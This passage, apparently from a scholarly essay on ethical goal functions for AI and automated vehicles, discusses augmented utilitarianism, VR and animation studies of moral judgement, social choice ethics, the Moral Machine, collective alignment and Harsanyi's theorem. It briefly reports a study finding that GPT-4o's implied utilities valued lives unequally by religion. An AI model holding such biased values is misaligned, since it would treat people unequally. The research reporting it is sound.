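That verdict is natural for a hedonist, but it is less certain under other theories of well-being. Ariely and Loewenstein list many domains in which people prefer sequences that improve, including payments, holidays, queues and pain. Someone who wants a bad experience to end gently may care about how it changes over time, which a sum of moments doesn't capture. I suspect that most people in the cold-water experiment would have changed their minds if they had seen the two totals, but that is a guess about what they would want, and for a desire theorist it matters whether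 the guess is right.

### Adding up what viewers feel

Aliman and Kester's remedy for bad predictions is to let people experience an event before it happens. A group of viewers watches a film of it, listens to an audio story, or enters it in virtual or augmented reality. Researchers measure how pleasant or unpleasant each viewer feels from moment to moment, and equation 3 in Aliman and Kester's paper on requisite variety adds up the readings:

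U_TotalAS(s, a, s′) ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt

Iₙ(t) is the pleasantness that viewer n feels at time t. The integral adds up this pleasantness from the start of the simulation to its end, and Σₙ adds up the viewers' totals. AS stands for "artificially simulated". For one viewer whose feeling stays constant, the score is pleasantness multiplied by the simulation's length. Here are four invented simulations.

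| Simulated event | Length | Pleasantness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet ride through a park | 10 minutes | +2 | 20 |
| A family reunion | 2 minutes | +8 | 16 |
| A traffic jam | 5 minutes | −1 | −5 |
| A crash that breaks a cyclist's leg | 10 seconds | −9 | −1.5 |

The ride scores higher than the reunion because it lasts longer. Duration may well matter to people who live through an event, but the score uses the length of the simulation. If an editor cut the simulated ride to seven minutes, its score would fall to 14 and the reunion would score higher, although neither event had changed. The last two rows give a worse result. The crash scores better than the traffic jam because the film of it lasts only ten seconds, even though the cyclist's leg takes weeks to heal.

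Dividing each score by the length of the simulation would correctly rank the crash last, but it would repeat the mistake that Kahneman and his co-authors saw in the cold-water choices. With the invented figures above, the short trial averages −8 per minute and the long trial about −7.3, so adding half a minute of pain would count as an improvement. Making every simulation equally long avoids both problems, but someone then has to decide which parts of an event to show.

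Equation 3 also measures the feelings of the viewers, who may not be the people affected. A film of life-saving surgery can be horrible to watch, and a viewer who hates cyclists might enjoy watching the crash. In both cases, how pleasant the event is to watch is a poor guide to how good it is, and may not even match the viewer's own moral judgement. If viewers experienced the crash as the cyclist, their feelings would be closer to his, but they would not have his broken legs afterwards.

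Aliman and Kester propose the equation only as a possible check before a system goes into use, and they call the simulated feelings a potential constituent of future well-being. The equation could be useful as a warning signal: if most viewers recoil from a simulated policy, its designers should find out why. But it is a narrower measure of the good than PERMA, which Aliman and Kester consider a better account of well-being than happiness alone.

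### Whether virtual reality removes bias

Aliman and Kester argue that the feelings people have during a simulation are less biased than the predictions they make in their heads. They add that immersive technology may encourage some forms of empathy and helpful behaviour.

The claim about predictions is testable. Suppose Maria predicts that sudden braking in an automated car will feel like −2. In virtual reality it feels like −5, and on a real road −6. Compared with the real ride, her prediction was off by four points and the simulation by one, so the simulation corrected most of her error. Events with long consequences are harder to test. A three-minute simulation of losing a leg might capture the shock, but it cannot show how life feels two years later, after a person has adapted.

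An ethical goal function also needs moral judgements, such as how much damage to the car should matter compared with a risk to a pedestrian. People's later feelings don't show whether such a judgement was correct. The experiments on automated vehicles mostly concern such judgements, so they can show that the format changes people's answers, but not which answers are better.

### Text, drawings and animations

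*A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 people recruited on campus. The questionnaire presented traffic scenes through drawings and written descriptions. Harm was likely in the critical scenes. In one, an empty car's brakes had failed and it had to steer towards one of two pedestrians. The non-critical scenes showed ordinary driving. Participants rated how relevant various considerations were, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely").

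Physical harm averaged 4.61 in critical scenes and 3.91 in non-critical ones, while protecting the car from damage averaged 2.01 and 3.80. Gros and colleagues considered the lack of immersion a limitation, because augmented utilitarianism is supposed to take emotional responses into account. They called repeating the study in virtual reality the natural next step.

To compare formats, however, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, chose 3D animations on an ordinary screen. One group of 103 people saw black-and-white drawings, and another 101 saw animated versions of the same scenes from above the car and from behind the pedestrian. Both groups also read a short description. Most participants were students. The drawings group's scores and make-up closely match those in the questionnaire study, so the two probably share most of their participants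 and should not count as independent evidence.

| Consideration | Type of scene | Drawings | Animations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Non-critical | 3.58 | 3.77 |
| Protecting the car | Non-critical | 3.81 | 3.11 |
| Pedestrian's moral responsibility | Critical | 3.12 | 3.55 |

All three differences were statistically significant. People who watched the animations also gave higher ratings to pedestrians' vulnerability and social status. Gros and colleagues conclude that animations made people more utilitarian. In a thesis covering experiments with text, images and 3D video, Gros writes that immersive formats promote outcome-oriented reasoning.

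The ratings for physical harm and the car fit that conclusion, but the rating for moral responsibility fits it less well. Whether a pedestrian caused the danger by crossing without looking is a question of fairness, as Gros and colleagues themselves classify it. A utilitarian who wanted only to reduce harm would have no basic reason to care who was to blame. The participants also rated relevance and did not choose what the car should do, so the study is clearer evidence of a change in what people attended to than of a change in moral theory.

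The design cannot show what caused the change, because the researchers studied the two groups about a year apart and the formats differed in movement, colour, detail and depth. Gros and colleagues say they cannot attribute the effect to 3D alone.

Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, separated some of these factors. Participants chose which of two obstacles a car should spare, and the obstacles included people of different ages and sexes. In the first study, 85 participants used either a virtual reality headset or a desktop screen, and each saw both realistic scenes and text. In the second, 93 participants wore headsets and made the choices at two speeds.

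The format made little difference to most choices. Across both studies, participants saved children in about 90% of the cases that included them and elderly people in about 10%. Participants valued elderly people more in realistic scenes than in text, which was the clearest effect of realism, although only the second study gave strong evidence for it. Time limits of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds also weakened participants' preferences about age.

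These results show that immersion doesn't always change moral choices much. They don't contradict those of Gros and colleagues, because choosing a victim and rating a consideration are different tasks. Immersion also doesn't always help people picture a scene. In a study of 103 participants, Janotta compared a written vignette, a real video and virtual reality, and virtual reality was not significantly better than the vignette at creating mental images of automated driving.

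### What would make a format unbiased

The result about elderly people shows why it is hard to call either format unbiased. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the word "elderly" may strip a person of every other attribute and make age stand out too much, in which case the text distorted people's choices. They also suggest that the elderly figures in the realistic scenes may have looked younger than intended, in which case the scenes distorted them.

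The choice of viewpoint poses a similar problem. Gros and colleagues avoided first-person virtual reality because it puts people in the position of a driver or pedestrian, and they wanted the detached view of an impartial observer. Aliman and Kester had recommended immersive simulations to bring people closer to what an event feels like. Such simulations should help people predict their own feelings, but may make them less impartial between drivers and pedestrians.

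One question in the comparison did have an intended answer: whether each scene was critical, meaning that harm was likely. For critical scenes, 83% of answers were correct with drawings and 81% with animations. For non-critical scenes, the figures were 60% and 50%. Gros and colleagues call this a "criticality bias" and suggest that movement and emotional engagement made safe scenes seem dangerous. People also judged 75% of the animated scenes relevant to decisions by automated vehicles, compared with 62% of the drawings. The animations seem to have been more convincing, but they did not make people better at recognising low risk.

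There is no independent standard for checking the moral ratings. Someone who thinks owners have a fair claim to an undamaged car could say the animations distracted people from that claim, while someone who thinks bodywork hardly matters beside a possible injury could say the drawings made the injury too abstract. They could agree on every number in the study and still disagree about which format to use. The choice matters in practice because different formats can lead people to different priorities, and Gros and colleagues point out that these priorities affect how the vehicles act.

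## Whose judgements count as society's

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) gives the example of an automated car that can cruise quickly or economically, and cites a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13% with the car's programming. The higher speed saves the occupants a few minutes, but the lower speed benefits almost everyone else because the car uses less energy and pollutes less. A car that learned how to drive from its occupants' preferences would probably drive fast, while one that learned from everyone affected by its emissions might slow down. The manufacturer could truthfully claim in either case that the car follows people's preferences.

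Baum gives the name "social choice ethics" to the view that a machine should follow the aggregate ethical views of society. He argues that society has no single aggregate view for a machine to find, because the result depends on three earlier decisions:

- **Standing:** whose views count.
- **Measurement:** how to find out what those views are.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine them.

Each is an ethical choice, since each can change what the machine does. With measurement, for example, an environmentalist who likes to drive fast appears to favour speed if the car records her driving, and to oppose it if the car asks her how people ought to drive. Either could be called her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, which found rates from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means the future matters more than the present, and an infinite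 rate means it doesn't matter at all. Much of the spread seems to come from how the studies measured discounting.

Designers cannot avoid these decisions by letting the machine work out who counts, because the machine would need somebody's views on who counts, and the designers would have to tell it whose to use.

### A vote about who may vote

Societies have the same difficulty without machines. Suppose a town has 1,000 adult residents, and another 800 people commute in to work. The town wants to know whether the commuters should have a say in how its automated shuttles drive.

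| | Commuters should have a say | Commuters should not |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 300 | 700 |
| Commuters | 800 | 0 |
| Everyone | 1,100 | 700 |

The commuters lose by 700 to 300 if only residents vote, and win by 1,100 to 700 if everyone does. Each electorate endorses its own membership, so neither result shows that the right people voted. The town could hold an earlier vote on who should vote in this one, but it would then have to decide who could vote in the earlier one. Eventually somebody has to apply a membership rule that no vote has approved.

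Baum's historical example is women's suffrage. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Most people now think the men made the right decision, but their reason is not that only men were entitled to make it.

Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. One popular answer is the normative premise that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on which decision is made, and so on which options are available. If the council can only set the shuttles' speed, the decision affects residents and commuters. If it can also close the main road, the decision affects the next town too. Another answer, also a normative premise, is to count everyone who must obey the resulting law. This is easier to apply but leaves out people across a border whom the decision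 harms.

Baum concludes that the usual reasons for asking society are weaker than they look. Designers can't avoid ethics by passing the question to society, as some hope to. Those who trust the wisdom of crowds need an independent standard to show that the crowd's answers are better. The remaining reason is that, in fairness, people should have a say in what affects them. Baum accepts the sentiment but thinks it offers weak support, because designers still impose their own views about standing, measurement and aggregation.

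He may underrate what fairness can still achieve. A designer who writes down how much a pedestrian's injury matters controls the answer directly. Giving every adult resident an equal say is also a moral choice, but it limits the designer's power because the designer doesn't know in advance what the residents will answer. This holds only if the designer can't change the rule after seeing the results.

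### Children, foreigners, future people and animals

A society can count a person's judgements, interests, or both. Aliman and Kester count judgements. Their formula for a societal function adds up the weighted preferences of N people. They first describe these people as the members of society and later as the "participating entities". The difference matters because people who don't participate, like people not yet born, count only through the participants' concern for them, unless the law constrains the function.

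About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Children cannot vote in elections because they may lack the judgement to choose well, but they certainly have interests on the road, where they walk and cycle but cannot drive. Baum thinks their exclusion may not matter much if their parents have standing. That is plausible for safety outside a school, though many parents also drive and want to save time. In other domains, children's own views may matter more. Baum notes that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, which could matter for a machine that talks to people on social media.

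A tourist crossing a street in Utrecht runs the same risk as a resident. A rule that the car must ignore nationality protects her interests even if she has no vote. But people on other continents bear some of the harm from a fast fleet's emissions, and that rule doesn't help them if the societal utility function gives emissions too little weight.

**Future people.** Nobody can survey people who do not exist yet, so they would need a proxy, such as an official who votes on their behalf. It is unclear how many votes the proxy should have. The Earth may remain habitable for a few billion years, so a proxy with one vote per future person would outvote everyone alive, while a proxy with a single vote would hardly ever change a result. In a 1963 passage that Baum quotes, the economist Stephen Marglin instead thought it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its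 present members.

Robots already manage livestock in some places. Baum warns that if they learned their values only from people, they could continue the cruelty of factory farming, or make it worse by replacing a farmhand's empathy with the management's indifference. Cows can't state their preferences, and researchers have to make large assumptions to infer them from behaviour or brain scans. Including a cow's pain in the function as negative utility would be simpler, but people would then have to decide how much weight to give it.

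Baum also considers machines that might deserve standing themselves. Software is easy to copy, so if every copy had a vote, whoever made the most copies could win. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) covers this kind of problem more generally. Someone who wants to influence a machine that follows society's values could try to change those values. In the extreme case, Baum notes, they could change society's membership through fertility policy or even genocide, which would give them an advantage under a rule that counts whoever exists at the time.

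### Whoever turns up: the Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a public website to collect judgements on a far larger scale than any earlier survey about automated vehicles. The site, launched in 2016, showed visitors a car that could not avoid killing somebody. Visitors chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve, and so which group of characters should die. A session contained 13 dilemmas. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

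The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so when the two groups faced each other, visitors spared the young about three times out of four.

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by their scores on the nine factors. Three clusters emerged:

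- A Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- A Southern cluster consists of Latin America together with France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The preference for sparing pedestrians who cross legally was about equally strong in all three clusters, but across individual countries it was stronger in richer ones with more reliable institutions.

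These differences are mostly in the strength of preferences, not their direction, but a utility function has to specify strength. Suppose people in one region think a child's life matters as much as 2.5 elderly lives, and people in another think it matters as much as 1.5. Both would save one child over one elderly person. If the car must hit either one child or two elderly people, the first region would save the child and the second would save the two elderly people. A single function with a figure of 2 would rate the options equally, and any other figure would give the choice that one region prefers and the other rejects.

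Separate functions for each country would reflect the variation, but a car driving across Europe might then change its priorities at the French border. A single worldwide function would need a rule for weighting countries, and the data don't show whether to count respondents equally or countries equally. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Counting respondents equally would give the largest group over 4,000 times the influence of the smallest, while counting countries equally would give each person in the smallest group over 4,000 times the influence of each person in the largest.

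The visitors were also self-selected. Awad and colleagues say that the sample may not match any country's population, though it may resemble the technically minded people who will buy self-driving cars first. But pedestrians who never use the internet have as much at stake as those buyers. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies prefer. Other researchers have since used the data to build voting models, which therefore reflect the same self-selected sample.

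### Legislators and experts

Aliman and Kester would let a panel of experts, for example from the legislature, stand in for society, which is harder to assemble. The experts should try to reproduce the utility function that society would have produced, so they are forecasting other people's judgements rather than contributing their own.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving set out what it thought was right, rather than forecasting public opinion. Its 2017 rules prohibit any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues point out that this clashes with the strong public preference for sparing children. The clash would count against a forecast, but a constitutional tradition of equal human dignity may be a good reason for the commission to overrule a majority. Awad and colleagues do not think policymakers must follow the public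 either, though they expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

Experts and the public may also disagree less than the Moral Machine data suggest. Visitors to the site had to choose a victim and could not opt to treat everyone equally. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that when they added that option, most people chose it for features such as age and sex. Experts and the public could therefore agree on the principle of equal treatment.

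### A sample chosen by a laboratory

A well-drawn sample avoids self-selection and gives ordinary people more influence than an expert panel does, but someone still has to choose the population to sample and the questions to ask. *Artificial Utopia* (2025), a paper on simulating democratic institutions, lists bias and manipulation in the selection of members and topics among the known problems of citizens' assemblies.

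AI laboratories have begun to consult samples of this kind. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) described a multi-stage process for using public input to train a language model, and OpenAI followed with a larger exercise. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports what about 1,000 people in 19 countries thought of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English.

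The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained the ranking. A separate AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with that model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

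OpenAI's researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After internal review, the company adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company clarified its guidance on political content for a broad audience, but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular groups. OpenAI explains that participants judged individual answers and did not have to consider wider risks, such as mass political manipulation.

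That is a sensible reason for caution, but it means the participants only advised OpenAI, which made the decisions. OpenAI also chose the prompts and did not check the final proposals with the participants. The 80% figure is also limited because it measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading.

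### Simulated citizens

Real people tire after a few dozen questions, but a general-purpose machine may need thousands of answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used simulated people instead. They had first asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and fitted utility functions to the choices. Among the disturbing results, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

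They proposed replacing such utilities with those of a citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary people drawn by lot. Their simulation worked as follows:

1. They took 373 outcomes and formed 12,746 questions, each offering a choice between two of them.
2. For each question, they drew six profiles from US census data, giving age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state. They made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability.
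3. A large language model, Llama-3.3-70B, played each citizen and voted. If four of the six chose the first outcome, its target probability was 4/6.
4. They trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose each outcome with its target probability.

On 2,550 questions kept out of training, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its political bias also visibly decreased. Mazeika and colleagues describe the method as a simple baseline and hope for better simulations.

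The experiment is good evidence that training can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target. It doesn't show that the target was American society's view, because the researchers scored the model against simulated votes, not real ones. The model that simulated the citizens was also one of the models whose values they had studied, so the simulated assembly could reintroduce some of the values they wanted to remove.

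The simulation also reflects decisions about whose judgements count. It has no foreigners and no independents, although many Americans identify with neither party. The model's instructions were not to assume far-left views for Democrats or moderate views for Republicans, which is a substantive claim about what the two groups think. The citizens also voted without discussion, although discussion is a large part of what a real assembly is for.

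Six votes give a noisy answer to a single question. If 60% of the population prefers the first outcome, six randomly drawn people will give it a majority only about 54% of the time, tie 28% of the time, and back the other outcome 18% of the time. Training on thousands of questions should average out much of this noise, but it won't correct errors in how the model portrays citizens.

### Removing malice

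So far, the judgements of everyone with standing have been counted unchanged, but some of them may be cruel. Suppose 100 people score how an automated car should overtake a cyclist.

| Group | People | Score for passing wide | Score for passing close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 15 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Drivers in a hurry | 60 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Drivers who enjoy frightening cyclists | 25 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

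The scores add up to 53.5 for passing wide and 60 for passing close, so the car passes close. If the last group did not enjoy the cyclists' fear, but wanted only to save time and scored the options as the other drivers do, the totals would be 56 and 52.5, and the car would pass wide, which is safer for the cyclists.

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi would have corrected the scores. He argued in 1977 that a social utility function should exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, our duty to help other people satisfy their preferences comes from goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. The sadist remains a member of the moral community and his other preferences still count, whereas a ban on felons voting excludes all of a felon's preferences.

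In the same year, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line, between personal preferences, about what someone gets for themselves, and external preferences, about what other people get. He argued that counting external preferences makes a person's share depend on how much others like or respect them. Kind preferences cause this problem as well as hostile ones. If people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer's wish in effect counts more than once. Dworkin doubted that voting could separate the two kinds, and he saw individual rights as protection against external preferences.

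Excluding external preferences, as Dworkin proposed, would remove most of what an ethical goal function is meant to contain. Someone who neither drives nor cycles but thinks cars should give way to children has only an external preference. Without such preferences, the function would be built from each road user's self-interest instead of from moral judgements. Dworkin was writing about justifications for government policy, not surveys of moral opinion, and anyone who applies his filter to such surveys has to account for that difference.

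Harsanyi's filter removes less, but somebody has to judge what counts as malice. A driver might say that cyclists ignore red lights and should not expect others to make room for them. That could be resentment or a view about fairness. The same question applies to the Moral Machine's visitors, who preferred to spare pedestrians who crossed legally. Baum raises a related worry about excluding antisocial people altogether, because ideas about madness and mental illness have changed greatly over time.

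### Removing ignorance

People can also be mistaken. Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a more ambitious version of this idea to a superintelligent machine. He imagined someone who wants a diamond and picks box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. In a sense, that person wants box B.

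Yudkowsky's machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would act where those wishes agree. He wanted to keep programmers from imposing their own morality, since he thought they "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". The proposal also allows for moral progress, since a slave-owning society's judgements might reject slavery once corrected in this way.

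Baum replies that corrected judgements need not be better. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded through careful reasoning that having children is wrong and that humanity should therefore die out. Few people hold that view before they study philosophy. Baum doesn't claim that reflection usually makes people's judgements worse, and one case couldn't show that it does. But anyone who rejects Benatar's conclusion is judging the correction by its result, and so already has a moral standard of their own.

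The designer must also choose how the process of correction works, including whether people reflect alone or together and whether they do so for a week or a thousand years. Yudkowsky preferred that people reflect together because he thought social life encourages niceness, whereas Baum points to groupthink and favouritism within groups. Yudkowsky tried to reduce the designer's role by letting people's extrapolated wishes guide the extrapolation. This has the same problem as the town's vote on its own electorate, because the machine needs a first method of extrapolation to find out which method people would want.

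The advantage of using people's actual judgements rather than corrected ones is that people can check them. A woman can object if a survey misreports her view of how cars should overtake. But if a machine attributes to her the view she would hold after a thousand years of reflection, her objection can be dismissed as a sign that she hasn't reflected enough. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to speak for people's "real" selves can ignore what those people actually say.

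Augmented utilitarianism takes a middle course. Its simulations correct some ignorance, mainly about how events will feel, and leave the scoring to the perceiver. It has no explicit filter for malice, but the agreed list of measurable parameters can act as one. If a pedestrian's race is not on the list, nobody can give it any weight. But the list doesn't show why someone gives weight to a parameter. Someone who dislikes cyclists can still put all their weight on whether a road user has broken the law, and the function will treat that weight as if it came from someone who cares about fairness.

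## Combining many people's judgements under risk

Once a society has settled whose judgements count, somebody still has to turn them into one score for each event. Aliman and Kester do this by addition. Equation 2 in their paper on requisite variety reads:

U_Total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Cᵢ is a cluster of related, measurable features of the event, such as several measures of injury. Citizen n chooses a form function fᵢⁿ, which converts the cluster into a score, and a weight wᵢⁿ for how much that score matters. The inner sum adds n's weighted scores to give n's overall score for the event, and the outer sum adds the overall scores of all citizens. Each citizen's weights must sum to 1. A form function can be a straight line or a curve, so a citizen who thinks the first reductions in risk matter most could choose a curve that flattens out. Legal rules can enter separately as constraints.

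Aliman and Kester compare the procedure to voting, where each person divides one vote among the clusters. They describe four steps: agree on a validation measure, agree on a list of acceptable parameters, have each member of society write a personal function, and combine the functions. Only the measure, the parameters and the method of combining need everyone's agreement.

Adding up the clusters assumes that each contributes to the total independently of the others. That is doubtful for safety and speed, because arriving early is worth little to a passenger who is badly injured on the way. Aliman and Kester put correlated parameters into the same cluster, where one form function can account for both. But grouping by correlation could miss this case, because speed and injury could be uncorrelated in the data even though the value of arriving early depends on whether the passenger is injured.

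### A steeper function

Suppose an automated car has two options. Option A scores 0.9 on safety and 0.2 on speed, and option B scores 0.4 on safety and 0.9 on speed. Three citizens use these scores unchanged and differ only in how much weight they give to safety and speed.

| Citizen | Weight on safety | Weight on speed | Verdict on A | Verdict on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
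| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Cleo | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Total | | | 1.79 | 1.85 |

The car chooses B. Suppose Ana's form functions are twice as steep, so that a safety score of 0.9 becomes 1.8 before she applies her weight. Her verdicts double to 1.66 and 0.90, and A wins by 2.62 to 2.30. Her weights still sum to 1, so she has obeyed the rule meant to give everyone one vote. Making her functions about 16% steeper would have been enough to change the result.

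This can happen without any change in Ana's preferences. With either set of functions, she prefers A to B and would accept and refuse the same gambles, so her choices can't show which set is right. Adding the utilities requires the further premise that one unit on Ana's scale counts for as much as one unit on Ben's or Cleo's. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility.

So equation 2 requires a fourth agreement, on a common scale. The obvious choice is to require every form function to run from 0 to 1, which would rule out Ana's steeper functions. The distance between the worst and the best possible event then counts equally for everyone. But Ana may have lost a brother in a crash, while Cleo may hardly care how cars drive. Ignoring this difference is reasonable if the purpose is to give people equal influence, as in elections, but not if it is to measure how much each of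 them has at stake.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends such comparisons and suggests a different unit, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice, which he takes from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. This might work for pleasant and unpleasant feelings, but it is hard to see how it would apply to Ana's judgement that a pedestrian's safety matters more than a passenger's time, since that judgement is not about how happy she is.

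### What the expected-utility axioms prove

The car also has to cope with risk, because it rarely knows what either option will lead to. The theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 concerns a person's preferences between gambles with known probabilities. Let L, M and N be any three gambles. The axioms are:

1. **Completeness.** The person prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
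2. **Transitivity.** If L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
3. **Independence.** If the person prefers L to M, they also prefer a gamble with some chance of L, and otherwise N, to a gamble with the same chance of M, and otherwise N.
4. **Continuity.** If the person prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which they are indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.

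A person satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that they always prefer the gamble with the higher expected u. The theorem doesn't fix u completely, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every utility, gives a function that represents the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature. This makes one person's utilities cardinal, but the theorem gives no way of comparing Ana's utilities with Ben's, which is why it could not be used to detect her steeper functions.

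The axioms describe a consistent individual, and showing that a society should satisfy them takes a further argument. The usual argument for transitivity is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the option they started with and less money. Independence has a similar defence. Someone who violates it can make a plan and then want to abandon the plan once part of the uncertainty has been resolved, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

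These arguments have some force for a government or a fleet of cars, which can waste money and lives by working against itself, but less for a society, which has no single budget or point of view. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, argue that since we assume individuals are rational, a rule for combining their preferences should preserve that rationality. But groups often lack properties that all their members have, and it isn't obvious that this is a fault. Completeness is doubtful for a society whose members disagree, as Korinek and Balwit accept. Continuity is also contestable, because it rules out giving any value absolute priority. A town that says no saving of time could justify any additional risk to a child violates continuity, even if it doesn't follow that principle in practice.

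An engineer can still reasonably want the machine to satisfy the axioms, since a car with circular preferences has no best option. But building it that way doesn't make society's preferences consistent.

### Harsanyi's theorem

If a society does accept the axioms, adding up utilities becomes much easier to defend. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed three things:

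- Each individual's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
- Society's preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. Later versions usually add that if nobody prefers M to L and at least one person prefers L, society prefers L. This is the strong Pareto principle, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

It follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as Peitler and Schlag note, but later authors repaired it in several ways, one of which is given below.

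1. If two gambles give each citizen the same expected utility, every citizen is indifferent, and so society is indifferent too. Society's utility V therefore depends only on the citizens' utilities, and we can write V = W(u₁, …, uₙ).
2. Consider a gamble that leads to result x with probability p and to result y otherwise. Each citizen's expected utility is p × uᵢ(x) + (1 − p) × uᵢ(y). Society also follows expected utility, so its score is p × V(x) + (1 − p) × V(y).
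3. Averaging the citizens' utilities and then applying W must therefore give the same answer as applying W to each result and then averaging. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property, so V = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b.
4. By the strong Pareto principle, society gains when one citizen gains and nobody loses, so the weights can all be positive.

A case with two people, Ana and Ben, and two fair coin tosses shows where the addition comes from. The first toss gives both of them a utility of 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The second gives Ana 1 and Ben 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each has an expected utility of 0.5 from either toss and is indifferent between them, so society must be indifferent too. This requires V(1,1) + V(0,0) = V(1,0) + V(0,1), which means Ana's gain is worth the same to society whether Ben does well or badly.

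Someone who values equality for its own sake would choose the first toss, because it always leaves the two people equal and the second never does. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* lists this among the principled reasons for rejecting a Pareto principle that applies to gambles. The objection has less force against equation 2 than against a sum of welfare, because Aliman and Kester's citizens judge whole events, including what happens to other people. Citizens who dislike inequality can therefore give unequal results a lower score. They would then prefer the first toss themselves, and the Pareto principle would no longer require society to be indifferent.

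Two recent results show that the theorem is more robust than its list of assumptions suggests. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a social utility function that violates the Pareto principle only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. This matters because a function estimated from surveys will never satisfy the principle perfectly. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) drops the continuity and completeness axioms. For a finite population, expected total utility still represents the social ranking, although the utilities may have to be more complicated objects than single numbers. Rejecting completeness is therefore not enough to avoid adding up people's utilities, which requires rejecting independence or the Pareto principle.

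The theorem does not determine the weights. In the example of the two options, weights of 1, 1 and 1 make the car choose B, while weights of 2, 1 and 1 make it choose A, and both sets satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions. Requiring society to treat people impartially does not settle the weights by itself, because equal weights mean nothing until someone has fixed the scale of each person's utilities. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem, which can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utilities has a meaning of its own. Harsanyi's separate argument about an impartial observer also requires comparing one person's utilities with another's.

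### Whether the numbers measure welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark denied that Harsanyi had justified utilitarianism, even if the weights are settled. Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, but the utilities in the theorem come from preferences between gambles and need not be proportional to welfare.

Suppose we can measure welfare directly, and two cautious people each have a utility equal to the square root of their welfare. One policy gives one person a welfare of 100 and the other person 0, while a second policy gives each of them 36.

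| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 100 and 0 | 36 and 36 |
| Total welfare | 100 | 72 |
| Utility | 10 and 0 | 6 and 6 |
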